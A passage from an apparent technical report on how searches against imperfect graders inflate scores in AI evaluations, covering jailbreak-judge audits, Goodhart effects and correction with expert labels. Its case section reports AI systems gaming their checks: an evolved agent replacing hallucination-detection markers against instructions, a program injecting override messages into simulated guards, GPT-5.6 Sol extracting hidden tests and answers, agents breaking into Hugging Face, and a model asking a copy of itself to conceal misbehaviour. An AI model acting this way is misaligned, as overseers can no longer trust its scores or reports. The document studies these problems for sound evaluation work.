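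The 25 attempts also make the result sensitive to judge errors. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 7.3% per prompt would reach 85%, since 1 − 0.927^25 is about 0.85. A judge that wrongly passed 7.3% of responses would therefore produce the same result for a target that never showed the behaviour. People can rule this out for false beliefs by spending a few minutes reading the winning responses, but reading may not be enough when the winning response is a laboratory protocol.

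## How selection inflates an imperfect score

The investigator study used 25 prompts per rubric, so the judge had 25 chances to pass a failure by mistake. Every search that makes many attempts and keeps the ones that pass has this problem, and it gets worse as true success gets rarer.

### More attempts, same precision

Suppose a configuration truly succeeds in one run out of 1,000, and the grader passes 90% of successes and 1% of failures. In 100,000 runs there are 100 successes, of which 90 pass, but 999 of the 99,900 failures pass as well. Only 90 of the 1,089 passes are real, so precision is 8.3%. In general, if p is the rate of true success,

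precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

Precision doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The table shows what happens if attempts are independent and the search accepts the first run that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that a run passes | Chance that a run truly succeeds, if all attempts go ahead | Chance that the search ends with a true success |
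|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 67% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 8.3% |

With 100 attempts, the evaluator will probably see a pass, even though the chance that any attempt succeeded is less than one in ten. With 10,000 attempts, about ten really succeed, but the search rarely returns one of them because a false pass usually comes first.

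More attempts help if an expert reviews every pass. Finding each real success then takes about 12 reviews, which cost roughly $7,300 at the opening case's rate of $600 per review. A better grader would reduce this cost, but its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the passes to be real. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, the evaluator would have to test the grader on about 3,300 known failures and see it reject every one.

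### The limit on resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that when a model writes solutions until one passes an imperfect set of tests, its accuracy on a task can't exceed the fraction of passing solutions that are correct, however many it writes. A weak model therefore can't match a strong one this way, as some researchers had hoped it could, if the strong model is right more often than that on its first attempt.

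They measured the limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The original tests served as the grader, and the much larger test sets in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ determined whether a solution was really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Weaker models' passing solutions were more often wrong, and many of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

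Part of this follows from the formula, since a model that succeeds less often has lower precision even with an equally reliable grader. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were correct.

Precision stays the same across repeated attempts at a single task, but across a set of tasks it falls with each attempt. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and solved 87% of the time, while the rest are hard and solved 13% of the time. The grader passes every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. A solution that passes is correct 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts are nearly all at hard tasks, where precision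 is 37%.

Retrying can therefore do more harm than good if false passes are harmful enough. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in one of the experiments, even though computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. False passes increased much more gradually for some models than for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The consequences are also different for an evaluator, because a false pass that goes to an expert wastes a few hours and does no other damage.

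Later work examines the grader's error rates. *T1* (2025) proves that selection works better when the grader rejects more of the wrong outputs, in a simple case where half of all outputs are correct. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the result depends on coverage, meaning how well the model's attempts include good answers.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) presents a method for choosing how many attempts to make and how often to ask the grader about each one, based on the grader's measured errors. The calculation allows for correlation between repeated verdicts. The tests include software agents, using results from 175 submissions to SWE-bench.

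### Why the winning score is too high

Selection also distorts graded scores, such as a rubric total or the predicted quality of a protein. Let V now be a configuration's true quality on a graded scale, and let its score be

S = V + e,

where e is the grader's error. Suppose V and e are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is then right on average for any configuration the evaluator picks in advance. But if the evaluator tests 100 configurations and picks the one with the highest score, that score will average 3.55 while the true quality averages only 1.77.

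The difference comes from the part of S that is error. To separate the two parts, find the number b for which V − bS is uncorrelated with S. If σ_V² and σ_e² are the variances of V and e, the covariance between V − bS and S is

σ_V² − b(σ_V² + σ_e²),

which is zero when

b = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²).

Uncorrelated normal variables like these are also independent, so V equals bS plus a remainder that averages zero whatever the score is. Configurations with score s therefore have an average true quality of bs. (If the mean of V is μ instead of zero, the average is μ + b(s − μ).) This applies to the winner too, because the search selects only by score. Here b is one half. The largest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.51, and S has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 3.55 and the winner's true quality averages half that, about 1.77.

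The number b is called the shrinkage factor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same factor and shows that it also holds approximately for other independent errors that stay within a narrow range.

| Configurations tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | True quality of the best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
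| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As the evaluator tests more configurations, the winner's true quality rises, but so does the gap between its score and its quality. In this model, the winner's average quality equals the correlation between S and V multiplied by the quality of the best configuration. The correlation in the table is 0.71. With a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator would have to test about 4,000 configurations to get a winner as good as the one the better grader picks from 10.

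Rerunning the winner reveals only the inflation caused by luck in individual runs. If all the error came from such luck, the winner of 100 would average about 1.77 in fresh runs. If it all came from the judge consistently overrating something in that configuration, the winner would score 3.55 again, so a high score that holds up in fresh runs may still be mostly error.

### When errors have heavier tails than true quality

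The shrinkage formula always predicts some gain from a higher score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this gain can vanish if errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows.

If quality V and error e are both standard normal, a configuration that scores 10 most likely has a quality of about 5 and an error of about 5, because two fairly extreme values together are much more probable than one value of 10. If V is still normal but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, an error above 10 has a chance of 1 in 1,000, while a quality above 5 combined with an error above 5 has a chance of about 2 in a billion. Nearly every configuration that scores 10 then has ordinary quality and a huge error.

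Kwa and colleagues prove that when V and the error e are independent and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V of the selected configurations falls back to the average of all configurations as the score needed for selection rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected configurations grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the difference between measure and goal is decisive. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

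A rare bug in the grader can have a similar effect in a search of ordinary size. If each configuration in the table above had a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a bug that adds 10 points to its score, the average true quality of the winner would be 1.61 with 100 configurations but only 0.97 with 1,000. The larger search does worse because it has a 63% chance of including at least one configuration that triggers the bug, and such a configuration almost always wins.

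Light-tailed errors aren't safe either if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scores of very good and very bad outputs are exact, while those of middling outputs contain normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores come almost entirely from middling outputs, so the average V of the selected outputs again falls back to the overall average. A judge that scores excellent and terrible attack plans accurately but mediocre ones erratically could produce the same result.

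Developers who train a model against a score often try to limit such problems by keeping the model close to its original version. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two versions give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues show that this constraint doesn't help when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. The model can raise its average score as much as desired by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores, while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

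They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random text, and one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the result for one of the random sets was ambiguous. This suggests the errors were light-tailed too, but it doesn't rule out rare sequences with very large errors, which an adaptive search might find.

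### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart effects into four types by cause. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that a symptom such as a high score with poor real results doesn't identify the cause. The table therefore includes evidence that would point to each cause.

| Effect | Cause | Example in an evaluation | Evidence for it |
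|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score includes noise, so choosing high scores also chooses favourable noise | A configuration takes the lead after three lucky runs | Its lead shrinks by about the predicted amount in fresh runs |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the usual link between score and success no longer holds | Longer laboratory protocols are usually more complete, so the judge rewards length, and the search produces 40 pages of padding | The judge agrees with experts on ordinary outputs but not on the highest-scoring ones |
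| Causal | Someone changes a feature that accompanied success without producing it | Successful agents scan the network often, so the evaluator tells every agent to scan more | The number of scans rises but the number of successes doesn't |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits their knowledge of the score | An agent that expects a judge to read its record describes a successful attack that never happened | The agent behaves differently when it learns how the evaluator will score it |

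Any inexact score has some regressional effect, but the evaluator can predict it with the shrinkage factor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four Goodhart effects to beat. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the link between the score and actual success can break suddenly, with no sign of this in the earlier data.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two kinds of extremal effect. The first comes from a rule that was always too simple, such as the judge's preference for length. The second comes from a real change in conditions, such as wind too strong for a gauge to measure. A judge that reads only the first 50,000 words of a record is like the gauge, because it may grade short runs well but miss every failure at the end of long ones.

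Choosing runs with a high score can have a different effect from changing agents' behavior to raise the score. An evaluator who chooses runs with many network scans may well get better agents, because skilled agents scan more. Instructing agents to scan more breaks that connection, since unskilled agents can follow the instruction too. A search that rewrites prompts in response to scores can add such an instruction automatically, raising the number of scans without making the agents more skilled.

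Incentives that the evaluator created can also cause adversarial effects. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. If a developer pays a contractor for every passing run, the contractor has a similar incentive to produce worthless passes.

### How true reward rises and falls under optimization

Gao and colleagues measured these effects under widely varying amounts of optimization. They couldn't afford enough human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as correct. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of them to serve as proxies. They optimized answers against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement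 learning trains the model that writes the answers to score well on the proxy.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of KL, the following curves fit the gain R in true reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

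The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at n = 100, the gain would be gone by about n = 5 million. KL grows with the logarithm of n, so an evaluator who searches somewhat past the peak loses little. However, an efficient search that steers toward high scores may go much further than random sampling.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true rewards. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The true reward didn't peak noticeably earlier when a larger model wrote the answers.

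Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, since regressional effects alone would slow the rise but never reverse it. Kwa and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the proxy's errors depended on quality. They favour this explanation over heavy tails because the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails.

These experiments used models based on GPT-3, but later studies found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a model directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, with GPT-4's preferences used as a proxy for true reward. A correction for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

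Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the limit depends on the data behind the proxy. If true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain can't exceed

σ √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2qM))).

Here M is the number of comparisons in the data and q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once KL exceeds the second term, more optimization can't raise the limit, and only more data can. With q = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this data limit by only 37%.

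They tested the prediction on proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward over values of n up to 8,192. This maximum grew roughly with the square root of log M, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to log M fitted about equally well. Because the true rewards came from a model, as in the 2022 experiments, the results don't show how far any proxy departs from what people or laboratories would find.

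### When optimizing a proxy still helps

Despite these limits, selection by an imperfect score often finds better configurations than chance. It works best when large scoring errors are very rare, when the search doesn't change the errors more than it changes quality, and when the evaluator stops the search before the true reward starts to fall.

The evaluator can partly judge this from what the search can vary. In the cyber experiments described earlier, rewriting an agent's prompt could make it better at finding a flag, but no wording could make a wrong flag match the right one. If a model-based judge had scored the agent's own report instead, a rewritten prompt could have improved the report without improving the attack. With such a judge, a search over tools may be safer than a search over writing instructions, provided the tools don't make the reports more convincing.

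Moderate selection has worked with proxies that are far from perfect, such as the reply predictor in the persuasion experiments and the computed scores in the protein experiments. Neither case shows what would happen with thousands of times as many options to search.

How much optimization is too much depends on the grader. The evaluator can't tell from the score alone, but can find out by checking the true quality of winners from searches of different sizes, such as the best of 10, 100 and 1,000. In the idealized table above, true quality rises by about 0.5 between the best of 100 and the best of 1,000. If true quality rises much less in a real search than the shrinkage factor predicts while scores keep climbing, the errors are probably larger among the top scores than in the sample used to estimate that factor.

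## Recorded cases of searches and agents exploiting their graders

Safety researchers often search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. The search usually uses a model-based judge to decide which responses are harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) had people label more than 6,000 responses that one judge had already classified as harmful. Most were harmless, and four other judges could barely distinguish them from the harmful ones.

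### A human check of jailbreak judges

The researchers took 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran five attack methods against four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A screening judge called StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and outside labellers who had passed a short quiz did the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

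People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) to be harmful, so nearly four in five of the screening judge's passes were false. The paper reverses these percentages and gives 78% as harmful. That can't be right, because it also reports that the number of responses fell with each step up the five-point scale, which means the top three points can't contain more than 60% of the total.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). One judge correctly judged only 45% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses to unmodified requests, but 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

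Changing the pass mark wouldn't have helped much. A judge that tends to score harmful responses above harmless ones can still be useful with a different pass mark, so the study also measured how often a random harmful response outscored a random harmless one. For one judge on the Llama model, the rate ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack method. The lowest rate came from a method that used a judge's scores to steer its search, and the highest from a closely related method that didn't. Exploitation of the judge would produce this pattern, but the comparison covers only one judge and one model.

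Using several judges didn't solve the problem either, because they shared many of their errors. At most one of the four judges was right on 971 responses, about 35% of the balanced set. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on 22% to 27% of responses.

### The method that went from first to last

Jailbreak studies usually count a request as a success if the judge flags at least one response to it as harmful. One study compared five methods, including one that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. In the study's main example, this method had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision.

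That correction suits a search that stops at the first flagged response. A search that collects several may find at least one real success. With a precision of 20% and ten flagged responses whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one real success is 89%. The errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower that chance. But an attacker who can recognise the real success might still prefer the method that came last, and the study recommends collecting several flagged responses per request.

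The study also found that responses didn't become more harmful as the searches progressed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people saw only the responses the judge had flagged. Suppose the judge flags 5% of responses at the start of a search and 50% at the end, and 30% of the flagged responses are harmful both times. The rate of harm has risen from 1.5% to 15%, but people still label 30% of the responses they see as harmful. Search against an unreliable judge can still find real harm. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges overstated success by up to 213%, but that people found considerably more harmful responses from a search of this kind than from its strongest rival.

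### How far the audit's results apply

The "coin flip" in the title refers to the judges' performance on responses that another judge had already flagged. Jailbreak attempts also produce many plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the same judges would probably have scored much better on a random sample of all responses. The study provides little evidence about harmful responses that the screening judge missed. Still, a search returns flagged responses, so errors on them matter most to an evaluator who relies on the search's results.

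The labellers recorded whether the model complied but didn't test whether its answer was correct. A response could count as harmful even if its code wouldn't run or its instructions would fail. A test of dangerous capability would reject some of these responses, which would lower the judge's precision further. The labelling could also make the judges look worse than they were, because a judge that rejected useless instructions would be marked wrong.

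The target models and the judges were all older open models, and one judge uses Llama 2. Responses from larger models were slightly easier to judge. Schwinn and colleagues expect the same kinds of failure in newer models but didn't test this. A frontier model judging with a careful rubric might do much better, as some of the judges described earlier did on other tasks.

The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The first figure is the sum of the two groups of labels, so the second is probably a misprint. These discrepancies are too small to make a poor judge look good, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

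An evaluator could restrict the test to requests that are easier to judge. On the best 41 of the 100 requests, the judges averaged 70% accuracy. But the researchers selected those requests using the judges' accuracy on the same labels, so some of the improvement may disappear on new responses.

### Loopholes in mathematical checkers

Searches also find errors in checkers that only do arithmetic. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite computer programs and keeps those whose results score best on a checker, an ordinary program that the user supplies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

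AlphaEvolve also found many ways to get a high score without solving the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao, who took part in the work, gives an example in his post *math discovery at scale* (2025). Paul Erdős had asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve's task was to find a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it.

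Computers round decimal numbers, so the first checker accepted distances that were equal to within a very small tolerance. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place. If four points are within a billionth of a unit of one another, their distances from any other point differ by at most a billionth. A checker that ignores such small differences would therefore have accepted a false solution to an open problem.

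Anyone who looked at the coordinates could see what had happened. The researchers then revised the score by scaling each polygon to a width of 1 and dividing the error by the square of its shortest side, so placing two neighbouring vertices a thousandth apart multiplies the error by a million. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew was possible, but it found none with four.

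Other loopholes came from conditions that have to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive at every point. A simple checker tests only some points, so a search can find a function that is positive at those points and negative in between. The researchers anticipated a similar problem when they used AlphaEvolve to search for the largest sofa that can get around a corner in a corridor. If the checker tests the sofa's position only at certain moments, the sofa may cut through the wall between those moments.

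They therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. For a three-dimensional version of the problem, this gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their best estimate of 1.84 and about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. The strict count was less than 2% below their estimate and still confirmed an improvement over the earlier designs.

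A correct checker can still test too few cases. On a tiling problem, researchers told AlphaEvolve to find a method for square grids of every size, but scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 4, 9 or 16. When they ran the resulting program on all sizes, it found the best possible tiling for every grid with a perfect-square side length, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

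According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later study with AlphaEvolve, mathematicians still have to design checkers that reflect the intended mathematics. Tao says this takes a "non-trivial amount of human effort".

### Tricking a cheap language model

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two games in which a language model was part of the test. In one, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could ask simple questions of another model, which knew the function but had been told not to reveal it. Scoring one program took hundreds of questions, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model. The search found ways of asking that made this model repeat the function in its answer, and the ranking of the best programs then depended on how quickly they got it to do so.

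The researchers caught this by reading the exchanges, then restricted the model to answering yes or no. That stopped the leak, but the cheap model often gave wrong answers, so the programs remained less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

The other game was a logic puzzle in which a program could ask two yes-or-no questions of three guards, some of whom might lie, and then had to choose one of three doors. The top prize was $110. The search soon found questions that logically guaranteed the top prize, but the grader underrated this solution. The program won only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards misinterpreted the complicated wording.

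Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search then turned to messages that pretended to change the guards' instructions and ordered them to tell the truth, which raised the average to $110, the score a perfect solution would get. But the final program no longer solved the puzzle, because it overrode the rules about who lies. The researchers couldn't have learned this from the score alone, but they could see it in the questions, and the model that wrote the programs had openly described its plan as an attack on the simulation.

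### Removing the markers used for scoring

In the cases above, the search changed what it submitted to the grader, but in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), it changed the record the grader read. In this search, coding agents rewrite their own programs. The search tests each new version and keeps every working one, so even a poor version can lead to a better one.

The researchers used the system to reduce hallucinated tool use. When the input was very long, the agent's underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, such as software tests, and made up the results. To detect this, the agent program added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in text written by the model, it was imitating a tool call.

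Each version of the agent attempted three programming tasks, worth up to 2 points each. It earned one point on a task if no hallucinations were detected, and could earn the second by using tools every time the model was called. Over 150 rounds, the best honest version averaged 1.67 points per task, equivalent to full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Another version averaged a perfect 2.0 after only two changes.

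One of those changes had replaced the markers with a different format, although the agent's instructions prohibited altering them. The model's input no longer contained markers to imitate, so the detector found none in its text, even though the hallucinations continued. The researchers found the cause by reading the code change that produced the winning version.

It is hard to say whether the agent was trying to cheat. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from it, and the comments in its change describe a more structured way of recording tool calls. The change raised the score, so the search would have favoured it either way. Zhang and colleagues report that such exploitation was more common when the agent could see the scoring code. Hiding the code did not eliminate it, because the agent could still edit the part of the program that contained the markers.

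### Agents that look for the answers during a run

METR (2026) caught an agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, exploiting its tests within single runs in June, during an evaluation on programming and research tasks. METR summarises such results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

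METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same simple agent program.

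The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how these runs count.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | When the treatment would be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have completed those runs honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The runs with cheating were no harder than the others |
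| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model would have completed those runs honestly |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. It is also far beyond the longest tasks in the test, so it is extrapolated from the results. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. All three treatments would count any cheating that METR failed to detect as a success.

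METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour estimate is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer, and lower than Claude Mythos's. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

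Whether cheating should count as failure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Cheating doesn't show that a model can write the requested program, but extracting hidden source code is a real skill, and it might be the one that a test of hacking ability is meant to measure. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a search over prompts could select for cheating, just as a search over agent programs could.

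In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the following month and concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked.

### How the cases compare

The table leaves out the Hugging Face incident and covers the cases in which the effect on a score or ranking is clearest.

| Case | What did the optimizing | Flaw in the grader | Size of the distortion | How people discovered it |
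|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak audit | Attack methods, some of which selected responses by a judge's score | The judge passed many harmless responses | 78% of the labelled passes were false, and the top method fell to last place | People labelled 6,642 responses |
| AlphaEvolve's polygons | A search over programs | The checker treated nearly equal distances as equal | A false solution to an open problem | The points were visibly clustered |
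| AlphaEvolve's guards | A search over programs | A cheap model followed instructions from the program under test | The average rose from $83 to $110 with no better logic | The researchers read the questions |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A search over agent programs | The agent could edit the markers that the detector relied on | A perfect 2.0, against 1.67 for the best honest version | The researchers read the code change |
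| GPT-5.6 Sol | The agent itself, during a run | Hidden tests and answers were within the agent's reach | 11.3 hours or over 270 hours | METR checked the runs for cheating |

The sizes are in different units, so they can't be ranked. A small numerical change can also matter more than a large one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose by only a third of a point, but that put a version that hadn't solved the problem ahead of every version that had made real progress.

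Some of these flaws are also easier to repair than others. Once the mathematicians saw the clustered points, they could change the formula and rerun the search. The jailbreak judges had no single fault to correct, and changing the pass mark or adding judges did not make them reliable. An evaluator can therefore often repair an exact checker after finding one bad winning result, but may need many more human labels to measure how unreliable a judge is.

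These cases don't show how often searches exploit their graders, because people tend to notice and publish the obvious cases. A polygon with overlapping corners looks wrong, and a perfect score after two changes is suspicious. Exploitation that raises many scores slightly would attract less attention. The jailbreak audit could detect widespread errors only because people read thousands of responses that a judge had passed.

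METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed more serious misbehaviour. If a later model seemed to cheat much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to hide its cheating. The incidents OpenAI had already reported included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

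## Correcting a cheap score with a few expert or laboratory checks

People had to label thousands of responses to show how often the jailbreak judges were wrong. Most evaluators can collect far fewer labels. In the opening case, the experts have time to review 50 of 10,000 runs. Their verdicts are gold labels, which are results the evaluator treats as correct but can obtain for only a few runs. Laboratory measurements can also serve as gold labels.

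Evaluators use gold labels for three purposes, and each calls for a different choice of runs.

| Purpose | Runs to label | What the evaluator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the winners | The highest-scoring runs | Whether the search found a true success | How often the other runs succeeded |
| Estimate the grader's errors | A random sample of all runs | The overall success rate and the grader's bias | Whether the best run succeeded, unless it happens to be in the sample |
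| Retrain or rewrite the grader | Runs that the grader is likely to get wrong | Why the grader makes mistakes | How accurate the new grader is on other runs |

Labels collected for one purpose often can't be used for another. For example, if 20 of the 50 highest-scoring runs are real successes, it doesn't follow that 40% of all runs succeeded.

### Several flagged runs and one precision figure

The simplest correction is to multiply the number of flagged runs by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did with success rates. If a search flags one run on each of 100 tasks and precision is 8%, the evaluator should expect about eight real successes.

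Searches often flag several runs per task. If K flagged runs each have a chance p of being real, the chance that at least one is real is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With a precision of 8%, the chance that ten flagged runs include at least one real success is 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of finding one should plan to review up to 36 flagged runs.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that precision is the same on every task. Ten variations on one attack plan may succeed or fail together, in which case the chance of at least one real success is only 8%, the same as for a single run. Precision may also differ between tasks. If it is 16% on half the tasks and zero on the other half, the average is still 8%, but the chance of at least one real success among ten flagged runs on a random task is 41%.

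Precision also has to be measured on the search's own output, because it depends on how common real failures are. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had a precision of 81.1% and a sensitivity of 76.0%. These figures imply that 96 of the 200 responses were real failures and that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of the other 104. If only 1% of responses had been real failures, the same error rates would have given a precision of 4.5%.

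### Prediction-powered inference

Precision covers only the flagged runs. To estimate the success rate across all runs, an evaluator can use prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine predictions but few real measurements. The method has three steps.

1. Average the judge's scores over all the runs.
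2. Have experts label a random sample, and average the difference between the expert's verdict and the judge's.
3. Add the two averages.

Suppose the judge passes 2,000 of the 10,000 runs, or 20%. Experts label 50 randomly chosen runs and pass 4 of them, while the judge passed 10. The average difference is (4 − 10)/50, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected success rate is 20% − 12% = 8%.

The experts' labels alone also give 4/50, or 8%, because the judge passed the same share of the sample as of the whole collection. The two methods give different estimates when those shares differ. If the judge had passed 12 of the 50 runs and the experts 5, the labels alone would give 10%, but the corrected estimate would be 20% + (5 − 12)/50 = 6%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge would have passed 24% of the sample but only 20% of the collection.

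The approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²_diff / n + σ²_judge / N).

Here n is the number of labels, N the number of runs with only a judge's score, σ²_diff the variance of the difference between the two verdicts, and σ²_judge the variance of the judge's scores. With N in the thousands, almost all the uncertainty comes from the first term. If the judge passed all four real successes, it disagreed with the experts on six runs, and the interval is 8% plus or minus 9 points. This is wider than the interval from the expert labels alone.

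*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average over all runs − judge's average over labelled runs).

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is the same as before. When N is much larger than n, the best λ is about the covariance between the two verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdict. In the example this is 0.064/0.16, or 0.4.

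| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20% | 19.2% to 20.8% |
| Expert labels alone | 8% | 0.5% to 15.5% |
| Both, with full weight on the judge | 8% | −1.0% to 17.0% |
| Both, with a weight of 0.4 | 8% | 1.9% to 14.1% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. The other three intervals are wide and rely on an approximation that works poorly with only four successes. An exact calculation from the expert labels alone gives 2.2% to 19.2%, or 220 to 1,920 real successes among the 10,000 runs.

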